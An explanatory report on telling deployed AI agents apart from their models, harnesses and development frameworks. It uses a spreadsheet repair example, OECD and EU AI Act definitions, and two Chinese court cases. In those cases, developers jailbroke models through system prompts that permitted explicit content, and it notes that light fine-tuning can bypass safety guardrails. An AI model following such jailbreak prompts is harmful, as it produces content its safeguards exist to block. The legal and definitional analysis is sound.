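# Telling agentic AI systems apart from models and development frameworks in catalogues of deployed AI

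## The parts of a deployed AI agent

An AI agent is a software product that works towards a user's goal over several steps, acting on files, websites or other programs. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that takes in and produces text, but the model is only one part of the product. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to act with.

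Anyone who compiles a catalogue of AI products has to decide what counts as a single item, and everyday names are a poor guide. OpenAI uses "Codex" for a suite of coding products and also in the name of a model, GPT-5.2-Codex. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, uses the word for just one product in the suite, a command-line program.

### One task, step by step

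Suppose an accountant sees the error #DIV/0! in cell H15 of a workbook's summary sheet and types "find out why, and fix it" into the side panel of a spreadsheet agent. Claude for Excel, an add-in from Anthropic, handles such requests, and Microsoft sells a similar product, Agent Mode in Excel. In the accountant's workbook, H15 divides the revenue in G15 by the customer count in F15. Somebody added rows 15 to 18 late and pointed their customer counts at an empty column of another sheet, so all four rows divide by zero.

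The first software to run is the *harness* (many writers call it a scaffold), the program that runs around a model in a particular agent. It builds the model's input by combining the product company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any preferences the accountant has saved, the name of the open sheet and, last, the accountant's message. According to Bolin, Codex's command-line program assembles its input in much the same way and adds a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. The model then receives the input as a sequence of tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text.

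The model first outputs a request for a tool call, giving the name of a reading tool and the range F12:H18. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own"; it emits a structured request, and other software performs the operation. Here, the harness reads the range, appends the formulas it finds to the earlier text, and calls the model again with the longer input. The formulas in rows 12 to 14 take their customer counts from column B of the sheet "Customers", and those in rows 15 to 18 take theirs from column C. The model then outputs a request to read both columns, and the harness returns their contents, which show that column B is full and column C is empty.

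The model now outputs a request to change four cells. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), a research project that trains models on spreadsheet work, provides a tool for this called `fill_formula`. The model supplies one formula and a range, and the tool's code adjusts the row and column references for every cell, which models often get wrong when they write out repeated formulas themselves. Here the request would contain the range F15:F18 and the formula `=Customers!B15`, and the code would work out B16, B17 and B18. Because the four cells already hold formulas, the harness shows the accountant the proposed change and waits for approval before running the request. Claude for Excel also warns before overwriting existing data and asks the user to confirm risky operations. The accountant approves, and the harness writes the formulas.

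Nothing in the model's input yet shows whether the repair worked, so the model next requests a check. In *Spreadsheet-RL* the tool for this is `recalculate_and_read`, which has Excel recalculate the workbook and then returns the new values. H15 to H18 now hold ordinary numbers. The model then produces a message that describes the fault and lists the changed cells. The message contains no tool request, so the harness displays it and ends the loop. The harness would also have ended the loop if the model had refused the task or reached its limit on output length.

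*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a set of test tasks for spreadsheet agents, divides tool use into three phases, inspect, implement and verify, and the accountant's small repair involves all three. The agent would have more to verify if the workbook showed no error code. While building Agent Mode, Microsoft found that many spreadsheet errors are hidden because the formula still returns a value.

### The loop in symbols

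Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, give a compact notation for this loop. On each pass, the model produces an action:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t))$$

The subscript $t$ numbers the passes. The state $s_t$ is everything the agent holds at that moment: the conversation, the tool results so far and any lasting memory, such as the accountant's saved preferences. The function $c$, which is part of the harness, selects and arranges the part of the state that the model receives. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its trained parameters. Given an input, it assigns a probability to each possible output (the dot stands for all of them). The sign $\sim$ means that $a_t$ is drawn from those probabilities, so two runs of the same repair can take different steps. The action $a_t$ is a piece of text, either a tool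 request or a closing message.

If $a_t$ is a tool request, the harness has it carried out and receives an observation $o_t$, for instance the contents of some cells, or an error message, or the news that the accountant said no. The harness then forms the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = C(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $C$ is the controller, the harness's rule for updating the state. On the third pass of the accountant's task, $s_3$ holds the original message and the results of two reads, $a_3$ is the request to fill F15:F18, and $o_3$ is the report that the accountant approved and that four cells changed. The next state, $s_4$, contains all of this.

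The parameters $\theta$ stay the same throughout the task. The model receives $c(s_t)$, not $s_t$ itself, and retains nothing between passes except what the harness puts back into its input. This matters little in a five-step repair, where $c$ can pass along nearly everything, but it becomes noticeable in long sessions. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may fill it. Once the token count passes a threshold, Codex's command-line program replaces the conversation with a shorter version, which Bolin calls compaction. Claude for Excel also compacts long conversations, after which the model may be working from a summary of cells it read an hour ago. The function $c$ can also add material that the user never typed. For example, Microsoft gives its agent a condensed reference to Excel's functions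 because the full set of controls runs to thousands.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, represent an agent as a pair, $\langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$, of model and harness. $\mathcal{M}$ may be several models, in which case the harness also selects which one handles each step. They divide the harness into six components, and the repair uses all six.

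| Component of the harness | Its job in the accountant's task |
|---|---|
| Observation interface | Turns cells and formulas into text that the model can take in |
| Context manager | Chooses which text goes into the next input |
| Control loop | Calls the model again after each result and ends the run |
| Action interface | Turns the `fill_formula` request into a write to F15:F18 |
| State and artifact store | Keeps the conversation, the saved preferences and the edited workbook |
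| Verification and governance | Holds the write for approval and checks the recalculated values |

### Names for the layers

The *model*, then, is the trained parameters together with the architecture one needs to run them. In the accountant's task it is whatever turned each input into a request or a message, and nothing more. (Standards bodies and lawmakers do not all draw its edge in the same place.)

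The add-in as a whole is an *AI system*, meaning one or more models, an interface to an environment (here, the workbook), and the configuration that connects them. It is also an *agentic AI system*, or *agent*, because it plans and takes actions through tools with limited human direction. A chat window that explained #DIV/0! and left the accountant to fix the formula would be an AI system but not an agent.

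An agent usually comes with *safeguards*, protections outside the model's parameters, such as filters, permission limits, approval steps and sandboxes (closed-off environments where code can run without affecting anything else). Official descriptions have moved towards counting these as parts of the agent itself. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), originally listed an agent's core components as the model, instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, tools, and the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. An update later that year added access controls, guardrails, human approvals, logging and monitoring to this list, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

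The programmers who made the add-in may have written its loop from scratch or started from a *development framework*, a reusable library or toolkit for building harnesses and agents. One example is the OpenAI Agents SDK, which Guo and colleagues describe as offering ready-made code for tools, loops, tracing (a record of each step) and handoffs between agents. Frameworks vary in how much they supply, but the accountant could not use one to repair H15, because a framework does no task until someone builds with it.

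An *agent builder platform*, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, is a finished product in which customers configure their own agents, usually without programming. This distinguishes it from a framework, though the two are easy to confuse because people make agents with both. Instead of installing the add-in, the accountant's employer could use such a platform to set up its own month-end checker by writing the instructions, connecting the shared folder, and choosing which steps need a manager's approval.

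Finally, a *deployment* is an agentic system as a particular organisation has configured and runs it. A customer's administrators can assign the Claude for Excel add-in to chosen staff, restrict which models appear in it, and send its traffic through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock instead of individual Claude accounts. On the enterprise plan, they can also block workbooks that carry certain sensitivity labels. Two firms with the same add-in may therefore run quite different deployments. For example, the accountant's request would fail at a firm that blocks the workbook's label.

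These layers can be combined in different ways. According to Microsoft's help page, a user of Agent Mode can switch between OpenAI and Anthropic models while the rest of the product stays the same. Codex's command-line program can send its requests to any service that implements OpenAI's interface. One model can also be used in many products.

### Who controls each part

IMDA describes a chain of parties behind an agent: model developers, providers of agentic systems, providers of tools, the organisation that deploys the agent, and its end users. Its January 2026 version put companies that sell builder platforms and companies that sell complete agents under one heading. The update gives platform providers different responsibilities from system providers and app developers, Baker McKenzie reports. With the maintainers of frameworks added, the usual arrangement looks like this:

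| Part | Who typically controls it | What that party can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developer | The parameters, through further training |
| Development framework | Library maintainers | The reusable code on which later versions of the add-in may draw |
| Harness and finished agent | Product company | Standing instructions, available tools, default approval rules, stopping rules |
| Agent builder platform | Platform company | The models, connectors and limits from which customers can choose |
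| Deployment | Customer | Who may use the agent, with which models and on which data |

The accountant controls something too, namely the saved preferences and the answer to each request for approval.

One company often fills several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, develops the Claude models and also sells the add-in. A harness can also belong to more than one party. A product company that builds on Claude runs most tools in its own code, but Anthropic runs web search and a few others on its own servers, inside a second loop that the product company only switches on. The text that reaches the model can also come from more than one source. When Codex's command-line program calls OpenAI's service, the program supplies the tools and instructions, while the server sets their order and writes the system message, which has the highest priority in the input.

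Tools from outside suppliers divide control of an agent among more parties. Claude for Excel can use connectors to pull in figures from two financial data companies, S&P Global and LSEG. In Codex's command-line program, the sandbox covers only its own shell tool, which runs typed commands on the user's computer. Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

### What gets a row

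A catalogue's *unit of entry* is the kind of thing that gets its own row. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as the first public database of deployed agentic AI systems. Its unit of entry is the system, and each entry lists the base model as one component alongside others such as tool use. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), has 30 rows with 45 fields each. It allows rows for builder platforms but not for development frameworks.

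A catalogue covering the accountant's agent could give a row to the model, the harness, the underlying framework, the add-in, or the add-in as this one employer runs it. The choice changes what the fields can hold. The developer field might name one company in the model's row and another in the add-in's. A field for "asks before overwriting cells" has no sensible entry for a model. The add-in's entry would be its default, while a deployment's would depend on what the customer's settings allow. The catalogue's designers have to decide which of these should get its own row, and consider what a reader loses when a single row mixes them.

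## Where a model ends and a system begins, in standards and in law

A catalogue that lists systems but not models has to distinguish between the two. Lawmakers do too, because they place some duties on companies that supply models and others on companies that supply products built on them. Official texts don't make the distinction clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gathers definitions from more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and from 37 academic studies selected from 896 search results. It counts 83 definitions of "AI system" and similar terms (some of them twice) but only 43 of "AI model", and many texts define a model only by its role in a system. Most of the official wording comes from a single textbook by way of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

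### How "model" came to mean the part that decides

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition, 2009), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use "model" to mean an agent's knowledge of how the world works. For instance, an agent that cannot see inside a closed fridge can use a model to predict that the food inside is going off. A different part of the agent decides what to do about the food. They describe an agent's choices by an *agent function*, an abstract rule that maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. They distinguish this from the *agent program*, the concrete software that carries out the rule on some machine.

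For a chess program, one could write the model and the agent function like this:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = m(s_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad a_t = f(p_1, \dots, p_t)$$

Here $m$ is a model in Russell and Norvig's sense. Given the board $s_t$ and a possible move $a_t$, it predicts the next board (the hat marks a prediction). The agent function $f$ takes the positions the program has seen, $p_1$ to $p_t$, and returns a move. A program can have an $f$ without an $m$, and in the textbook only "model-based" agents have a model.

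The language model in a present-day agent has the form of $f$, since it maps text to an action. In the vocabulary of 2009, it is closer to an agent function than to a model. Three OECD texts show the term "model" shifting to this function.

*Scoping the OECD AI Principles* (2019) adopts the textbook's scheme under new names. An AI system has sensors, actuators and, between them, an "operational logic" that turns sensor data into recommendations, predictions or decisions. The operational logic is nearly the same as the agent function. A model is still a representation of the environment, but the OECD now assumes that every AI system has one and describes it as the system's core. Sun and colleagues find other unresolved issues in the 2019 text. Sensors and actuators can be people, so a program that calculates credit scores is a complete AI system only together with the bank staff who act on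 the scores. The text also describes a self-driving car as a radar, an engine and a logical mapping, without mentioning the computer that runs the mapping.

The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) defines "AI model" separately, still as a representation, but its diagram puts the label "AI model" where "operational logic" had been. To simplify the scheme, the OECD also merged perceiving with the model's input data, so the inputs in the diagram run straight from the environment into the model. The text also describes models as interacting with their environments. Sun and colleagues reject this, pointing out that a game-playing model outputs a probability for each move and the software around it makes the move. The accountant's repair was divided between the model and the harness in the same way.

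The OECD's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Updated OECD Definition of an AI System* (2024) widened the meaning of "model" to accommodate systems that contain no representation of their environment. In model-free reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in which situation. The result is a policy, a trained rule that maps situations to actions. The memorandum describes a model as a core component "used to make inferences from inputs to produce outputs", and counts a policy as one. It also keeps the older senses of the word.

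| Text | What "model" means | What turns inputs into actions |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, 2009 | Knowledge of how the world works, in some agents only | The agent function |
| OECD, 2019 | A representation of the environment, in every system | The operational logic |
| OECD, 2022 | A representation in the text, the operational logic in the diagram | The AI model, going by the diagram |
| OECD, 2024 | Any component that infers outputs from inputs, with the older senses alongside | The AI model |

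Sun and colleagues see compounding confusion in this history. That is fair of the 2022 diagram, but the newer meaning suits language models better than the old one. Their own example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. After its first round of training, it was a model of the text it had learned to predict. Further training made it a more useful assistant but a less accurate representation of that text (it wrote fewer offensive things, for example), and nobody thought it had become less of a model. Sun and colleagues therefore build on the 2024 sense and drop the others.

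The OECD could be somewhat loose in its definitions because its texts are not legally binding. It conceded in 2024 that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist" and said that its definition of a system deliberately left liability aside. The European Union then used almost the same definition in a binding law, though the OECD had itself revised its text with the EU's draft in view. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its provider places it on the market. The Act does not define a plain "AI model". Recital 97, in the explanatory preamble, comes closest by describing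 models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface.

### A test for what belongs to the model

Sun and colleagues fill this gap with the two definitions applied earlier to the accountant's add-in. A model is the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system is the model plus an interface, configuration and any other components. An agent with its memory and tools is clearly a system under these definitions, which cover only neural networks.

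To decide whether a part belongs to the model or only to the wider system, they started from three properties in the OECD's 2024 description: the part is core to making inferences, its parameters change while developers build the model, and those parameters usually stay fixed after release. They then reduced these to two questions, whether the part is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. A part belongs to the model only if both answers are yes.

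| Element | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | No, an input | No | No |
| Retrieval database | Yes, if the developer builds it in | No | No |
| Temperature | No, a setting | No | No |
| Trained filter | Yes | Yes | In some cases |
| LoRA adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, clearly belong to the model. A system prompt holds the product company's standing instructions. It can greatly change a product's behaviour, but it is text that the company can rewrite in a minute without any training. Sun and colleagues waver between calling a stored system prompt a component and calling it an input, but it is outside the model either way. A retrieval database holds documents that software looks up and pastes into the model's input, so it contains data and no parameters.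 Temperature is a number that controls how far the choice of the next token departs from the most likely one. Under the definition of a system, such settings and prompts are part of the configuration.

A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) needs a little arithmetic. It is a cheap way of retraining a model. The developer freezes a large table of weights, $W$, and trains two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, whose product corrects it:

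$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$, the adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. The adapter is small, but it consists of trained parameters and only adjusts the weights the developer attaches it to. Sun and colleagues count it as part of the model.

The two questions are not quite enough. Architecture is not a trained parameter, so applying them strictly would exclude it, and the trained parameters alone could not compute anything. Sun and colleagues include architecture for this reason, but only in the narrow sense of the full graph of operations and connections. "Transformer", the family to which most language models belong, is too general to be part of any particular model.

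They also count several trained parts as one model when the parts jointly produce a single inference and cannot produce it separately. An adapter and its base model therefore count as one model. So do the pieces of a mixture-of-experts model, a network in which an internal router sends each token through a few of many blocks, because no block could answer a question alone.

### Hard cases

Suppose a developer sells a language model with a filter, a small neural network that checks each answer and blocks dangerous ones. The filter is a component made of trained parameters, so it seems to pass the test. Yet Sun and colleagues elsewhere class output filters and guardrails as system-level components outside the model. Their rule about joint inference offers a way to reconcile the two statements. The language model can generate its answer without the filter, and the filter can classify text from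 any source. The filter is therefore a second model inside the system, with parameters that are not part of the language model. A filter that only checks for forbidden words contains no model.

The seller may still market the whole bundle as "a model", and developers use both "model card" and "system card" for documents with much the same contents. Sun and colleagues hold that the label doesn't change what the bundle contains, and that the seller should still have a model provider's duties because the bundle includes a model. They support a 2025 proposal by Chin and Holtman that every provider should state in its documentation where it considers its model to end. This would help anyone filling in a catalogue's "base model" field.

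Reasoning models that have learned to use tools are also hard to classify. They produce a long stretch of intermediate text before answering, and developers now train many of them to call a search engine or run code along the way. The learned tendency to request a search is stored in the weights and is therefore part of the model, but the search engine and the loop that carries out the request are not. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 definition by Sharkey and colleagues under which a model with no other parts can count as a system. They disagree with it because a model alone has no channel to any environment. In their view, a file of weights on a disk is a model, and it becomes part of an agent once a harness runs it.

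Customers seldom receive the model as a file. Because Anthropic runs Claude's web search itself, a programmer who sends a request to a product priced as a model may get an answer produced by a system. The component test still classifies the parts correctly, but an outsider who sees only the finished answer cannot apply it. The AI Agent Index had to decide how to treat reasoning models in its own entries.

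A single product name can also cover several models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picked between them. Both models could answer a question alone, so by the rule about joint inference they were two models, and GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system. The router, like the filter, is a third model if it is a trained classifier and configuration if it follows written rules. A mixture-of-experts model also has what engineers call a "router", but it counts as one model because its experts cannot work separately. A catalogue needs to list the models in a product like GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and the company can change that list without renaming the product.

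Sun and colleagues leave open whether an agent's tools belong to the system. The definition includes "any additional components" but gives no rule for what counts as one. In the accountant's add-in, the tool that fills a column with formulas is code that a product company could write and ship with the rest, so it would be odd to leave it out. A connector to a financial data supplier is harder to classify because another company runs it and can change it overnight. Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators look for separable units with their own responsible party and their own point of control, which would put the connector outside the system. IMDA, by contrast, lists tools among an agent's core components. A catalogue doesn't need to resolve this disagreement if it records who supplies each tool.

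Retrieval data raises the same doubt. Sun and colleagues class a built-in database as a system component, but in their list of limitations they ask whether the data might be external. They also ask whether a developer who changes a network's activation functions (the fixed mathematical steps between its layers) but not its weights has made a new model. Their definition includes the architecture, so the model has certainly changed. They do not say whether it is now a different model for legal purposes, a question that matters a good deal in Europe.

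### Duties on each side of the EU's line

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of high-risk AI systems (Article 16) and providers of general-purpose models (Article 53). Rules for reporting serious incidents are divided the same way. One company can have both sets of duties. Anthropic makes both the Claude models and the spreadsheet add-in, whereas a smaller firm that built a rival add-in on Claude would normally be responsible only for the system.

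The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on its help site for the law, the European Commission reasons that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will also be an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The rules for both then apply. The Commission says "typically" because people use "agent" for different kinds of artefact and the law does not define it. It describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

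Some duties on systems already apply. The Act bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and the Commission notes that complying with these bans may require safeguards in an agent's design. Since 2 August 2026, the transparency rules in Article 50 have covered agents that interact with people or generate content. The heavier requirements for high-risk systems were originally set for August 2026 and August 2027 but have been delayed. In spring 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to simplify the Act, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所. The European Commission now gives the start dates for the high-risk requirements as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

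The Act sets additional duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51 and Annex XIII, how autonomously a model can work and how it uses tools can determine whether the Commission places it in this group. European law thus treats the capacity for tool use as a property of the model, much as the component test does, and treats the agent that uses the tools as a system.

Article 55(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists steps they might take, including filtering inputs and outputs, staging access through the provider's programming interface, and offering tools to downstream companies. None of these changes the model's parameters. The EU therefore expects model providers to build parts of a system to make a model safe.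 Sun and colleagues see no contradiction in this, and there need not be one, because a model's provider can have duties that don't involve altering the model. However, these safeguards may be absent when someone runs the weights elsewhere.

The line between model and system matters most when one company modifies what another made. For high-risk systems, Article 25(1)(b) transfers the provider's duties to anyone who makes a substantial modification. The rule for general-purpose models is less explicit. Under Recital 97, modifying or fine-tuning a model can produce a new one. Whoever develops a model and places it on the market is a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modification may produce a new model if it uses one third of the original training compute. If the original took $3 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the threshold would be $10^{25}$. The law firm's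 digest also lists a Commission guide for providers of general-purpose models among the news of April and May 2026, so the fraction may have changed since.

Compute is easy to measure but is a poor predictor of behaviour. Sun and colleagues cite work by Volkov (2024) in which light fine-tuning bypassed a model's safety guardrails. An adapter with 0.4 per cent as many numbers as the table it corrects could plausibly do the same with a tiny fraction of the threshold compute, while extra training that uses far more compute might change behaviour rather little.

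Other scholars have proposed to judge the modification itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) would measure how far a model's behaviour has changed, either directly or through proxies. Hacker and Holweg (2025) divide modifications into insubstantial ones, such as system prompts, retrieval and minor fine-tuning, and substantial ones, such as major fine-tuning and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its built-in restrictions. Sun and colleagues object that both proposals assess how much a model has changed without first defining what the model is. Hacker and Holweg's categories also overlap in practice, because a developer can jailbreak a model with a system prompt, and that act fits both categories. A court in Shanghai had to deal with such an act.

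### The AlienChat case

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app whose users paid a membership fee to chat with AI characters. In 2023, its two developers connected the app to overseas language models instead of training their own. They did this without the security assessment or registration that China requires, and wrote the system prompts themselves. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that one statement in the prompts said "explicit sexual content is allowed" and another freed the characters from morality, ethics and law. The developers also set up popularity rankings and rewards to attract more users. Police arrested them in April 2024 after a user complained. By then the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying.

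In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both developers of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. Examiners had randomly sampled 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29 per cent, as obscene. These came from 141 of the users. The court reasoned that the developers had played a decisive role in producing the content because they had written and modified system prompts to get past the model's ethical limits. It added, citing China's interim rules on generative AI, that a service provider bears a producer's responsibility for what its service generates.

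The defence blamed the model. In the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), Zhou Xiaoyang, the lawyer for one of the developers, said that the foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic replies and that technical experts had testified to this. He said his client had edited the prompt only to make the characters cleverer and more responsive to users' feelings, and that users had steered the one-to-one conversations, which nobody else saw. He added that a lot was being asked of a start-up, "especially since we didn't develop the base model". Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that the developers had supplied a tool and at most helped users, and that punishing them was questionable when no users had been charged.

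Sun and colleagues hold that their definitions lead to the court's conclusion, because the developers changed the system's behaviour through parts that lie outside the model. The definitions do establish whose work the prompt was. They cannot show how much of the behaviour came from it. Write $R(m, p)$ for the share of chats that turn out obscene when model $m$ runs with system prompt $p$. The examiners' 29 per cent is an estimate of $R$ for the app as its developers ran it. The effect of the prompt is a difference:

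$$R(m, p) - R(m, p_0)$$

where $p_0$ is a neutral prompt. If the defence was right about the foreign models, $R(m, p_0)$ was already high and the difference small. One would also like to know $R(m', p)$, the share for a stricter model $m'$ under the developers' own prompt. It could be close to zero, in which case the obscene chats needed both the permissive prompt and the permissive model, and no way of dividing the blame into percentages would be quite right.

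According to Zhang, Zhou told reporters that the main issues in the appeal were what had caused the output and how far the prompts had influenced it. Zhou asked the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court to hear AI experts and to allow experiments on whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. That standard is demanding, because a prompt can make an outcome much more likely without making it certain. The court adjourned in January 2026 to consider the technical evidence and held a second hearing in May.

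On 3 December 2026 the appeal court upheld both sentences but changed the offence to producing *and disseminating* obscene materials for profit, 刘 (2026) reported for the Beijing News in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. The defence lawyer confirmed the outcome in 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). Neither newspaper reports the appeal judges' reasons, so it is unclear whether they accepted the lower court's account of causation or thought the point less important than the defence did. The prompts were evidence of intent as well as causation, and they would be evidence of intent whatever an experiment might have found.

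The authorities had disagreed about the offence from the start. 刘 records that the police detained one developer for producing obscene materials, the prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating them, and the indictment was for disseminating alone. The distinction loosely matches the dispute about layers, because someone who only disseminates passes on content that came from elsewhere, which is close to how the defence described an app built on another company's model. After the appeal ruling, the developers stand convicted of both producing and disseminating.

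A second Chinese court has reached a similar view. In 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a judge in Yuyao, Zhejiang, explains the conviction of six people who ran a paid service for sexual chats and images. They had jailbroken a base model by rewriting system prompts and had set up character cards for users to choose from. The service generated more than 370,000 still images and took in about 24,000 dollars. The defendants argued that users picked the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users acted only within a technical framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. It gave them prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

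The Yuyao judge said the defendants had "trained" a general-purpose tool into a criminal one, and the Shanghai district court used the same verb about AlienChat. Writing a system prompt or a character card is not training in the technical sense, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The convictions do not depend on the word, but a reader who took it literally would record both cases as modifying a model, when the conduct the courts stressed was configuring a system.

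### Disputes over data

Both Chinese courts dealt with people who controlled the layers around a model but had no part in making it. Complaints about data are different because the same data can be stored in a database, where they can be deleted, or leave traces in the model's weights, which mostly can't be removed. Sun and colleagues assign training data to the model, because they shape its parameters, and data that software looks up at runtime to the system.

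In 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because it saw no proper legal basis for OpenAI's use of personal data in training. That complaint concerned the model, but the order applied to the service. OpenAI restored access after adding disclosures and ways for users to exercise their rights, and did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the data from earlier training. Because OpenAI owned both the model and the service, the authority was dealing with a company that could change either. A firm that had built a chat product on another company's model could have shut down the product but could not have changed the model's weights.

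Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, also controlled both layers, and in the United States it benefited from keeping them apart. It collected photographs from websites and social media, more than 50 billion by 2024, and turned the faces into lists of numbers that its software compares with an uploaded picture. Clearview argued that the recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from this database. Under the settlement of a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview may not open the database to most private entities in the country, or to anyone in Illinois for five years, but it can still sell the algorithm without the database.

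The component test divides Clearview's product at the same point as the settlement, with the trained algorithm as the model and the stored faces as part of the system. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia, however, objected to the whole product. They treated the lists of numbers representing faces as biometric data that remain linked to identifiable people, and Clearview cannot operate in those places. Privacy law accounts for most of the difference from the settlement, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, and regulators could not have used any definition of "model" to decide whether those numbers are biometric data.

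## What a development framework is and how it differs from a finished agent

A company that wants an agent rarely writes the whole harness. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), when outside programmers first got access to Claude in 2023, each request produced one turn of text, and anyone who wanted an agent had to write the loop around it. A simplified version of that loop in Anthropic's programming guide *Migration* takes about 25 lines of Python. Most of the work is in the code around the loop, which handles tasks such as storing the conversation, running tools safely and recovering from crashes. A development framework supplies some or all of that code in reusable form.

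OpenAI's *Agent definitions*, a guide to the company's Agents SDK, shows how little a programmer using a framework has to write. Its example, "Weather bot", is 18 lines long. The programmer gives it a name, a one-sentence instruction, a model and one tool, which consists of a description, the input it expects (a city) and a function to run. The framework handles the exchange between the model and the function. The function in the example returns "sunny" for every city, and the framework would pass on that answer whether or not it was true.

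Most frameworks also include connectors to different companies' models, so that a programmer can change the model without rewriting the rest. They store earlier turns and a trace of each run, and can coordinate several agents. OpenAI suggests splitting an agent in two when part of the job needs different tools or a different approval policy, and its Agents SDK lets one agent hand the conversation to the other. The SDK can also pass data, such as the logged-in user's identity, to the tools' code without sending it to the model.

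The builder has to supply everything else. OpenAI recommends the SDK to builders whose own server will handle deployment, the tools' code, stored state and approval decisions. One can write the division like this:

$$A = F(\theta, g, T, P, U)$$

A finished agent combines a framework's code with a model, instructions that give the agent its purpose, tools, rules on what it may do with them, and a set of people who can use it. The builder chooses the instructions, tools, rules and users. A framework on its own is only the code, without a model or any of these choices.

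### Two agents from one library

Suppose the accountant's employer uses the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's library, to build two agents that run on the same Claude model. One, the lease reader, answers questions about the property leases in one folder. The other, the server keeper, runs every night on the company's file server, where it deletes old files and restarts stopped programs.

| Setting | Lease reader | Server keeper |
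|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer questions about these leases | Free disk space and restart failed programs |
| Tools approved in advance | Read, Glob, Grep | Read, Glob, Grep |
| Permission mode | `dontAsk` | `bypassPermissions` |
| People present during a run | The employee who asked | Nobody |
| A plausible bad outcome | A wrong date for a rent review | The loss of the company's files |

Read opens a file, Glob finds files by name and Grep searches their text. Both agents have the same list of approved tools, but its effect depends on the permission mode. In `dontAsk` mode, the harness refuses any request for which it would otherwise have asked permission. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it approves nearly everything, including tools that the builder never listed. Anthropic warns that an agent with only Read on its list can still write files and run shell commands in this mode.

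If the model requests a folder deletion, the lease reader's harness rejects the request, and Claude then typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed. The server keeper's harness deletes the folder. The model could be equally likely to make this request in both cases because, as Anthropic notes, the surrounding software, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Copying the approved list into a catalogue's "tools" field would make the two agents look alike.

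The framework does set some limits. On Linux and macOS, the server keeper will not start in `bypassPermissions` mode with full administrator rights unless it is inside a recognised sandbox, and by default the harness does not automatically approve certain drastic deletions, such as removing a user's whole home folder. The lease reader can still run read-only shell commands, since these need no approval. But the builder decides most of what makes one agent riskier than the other, and nobody could learn those decisions from the library's name.

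### What the makers call their products

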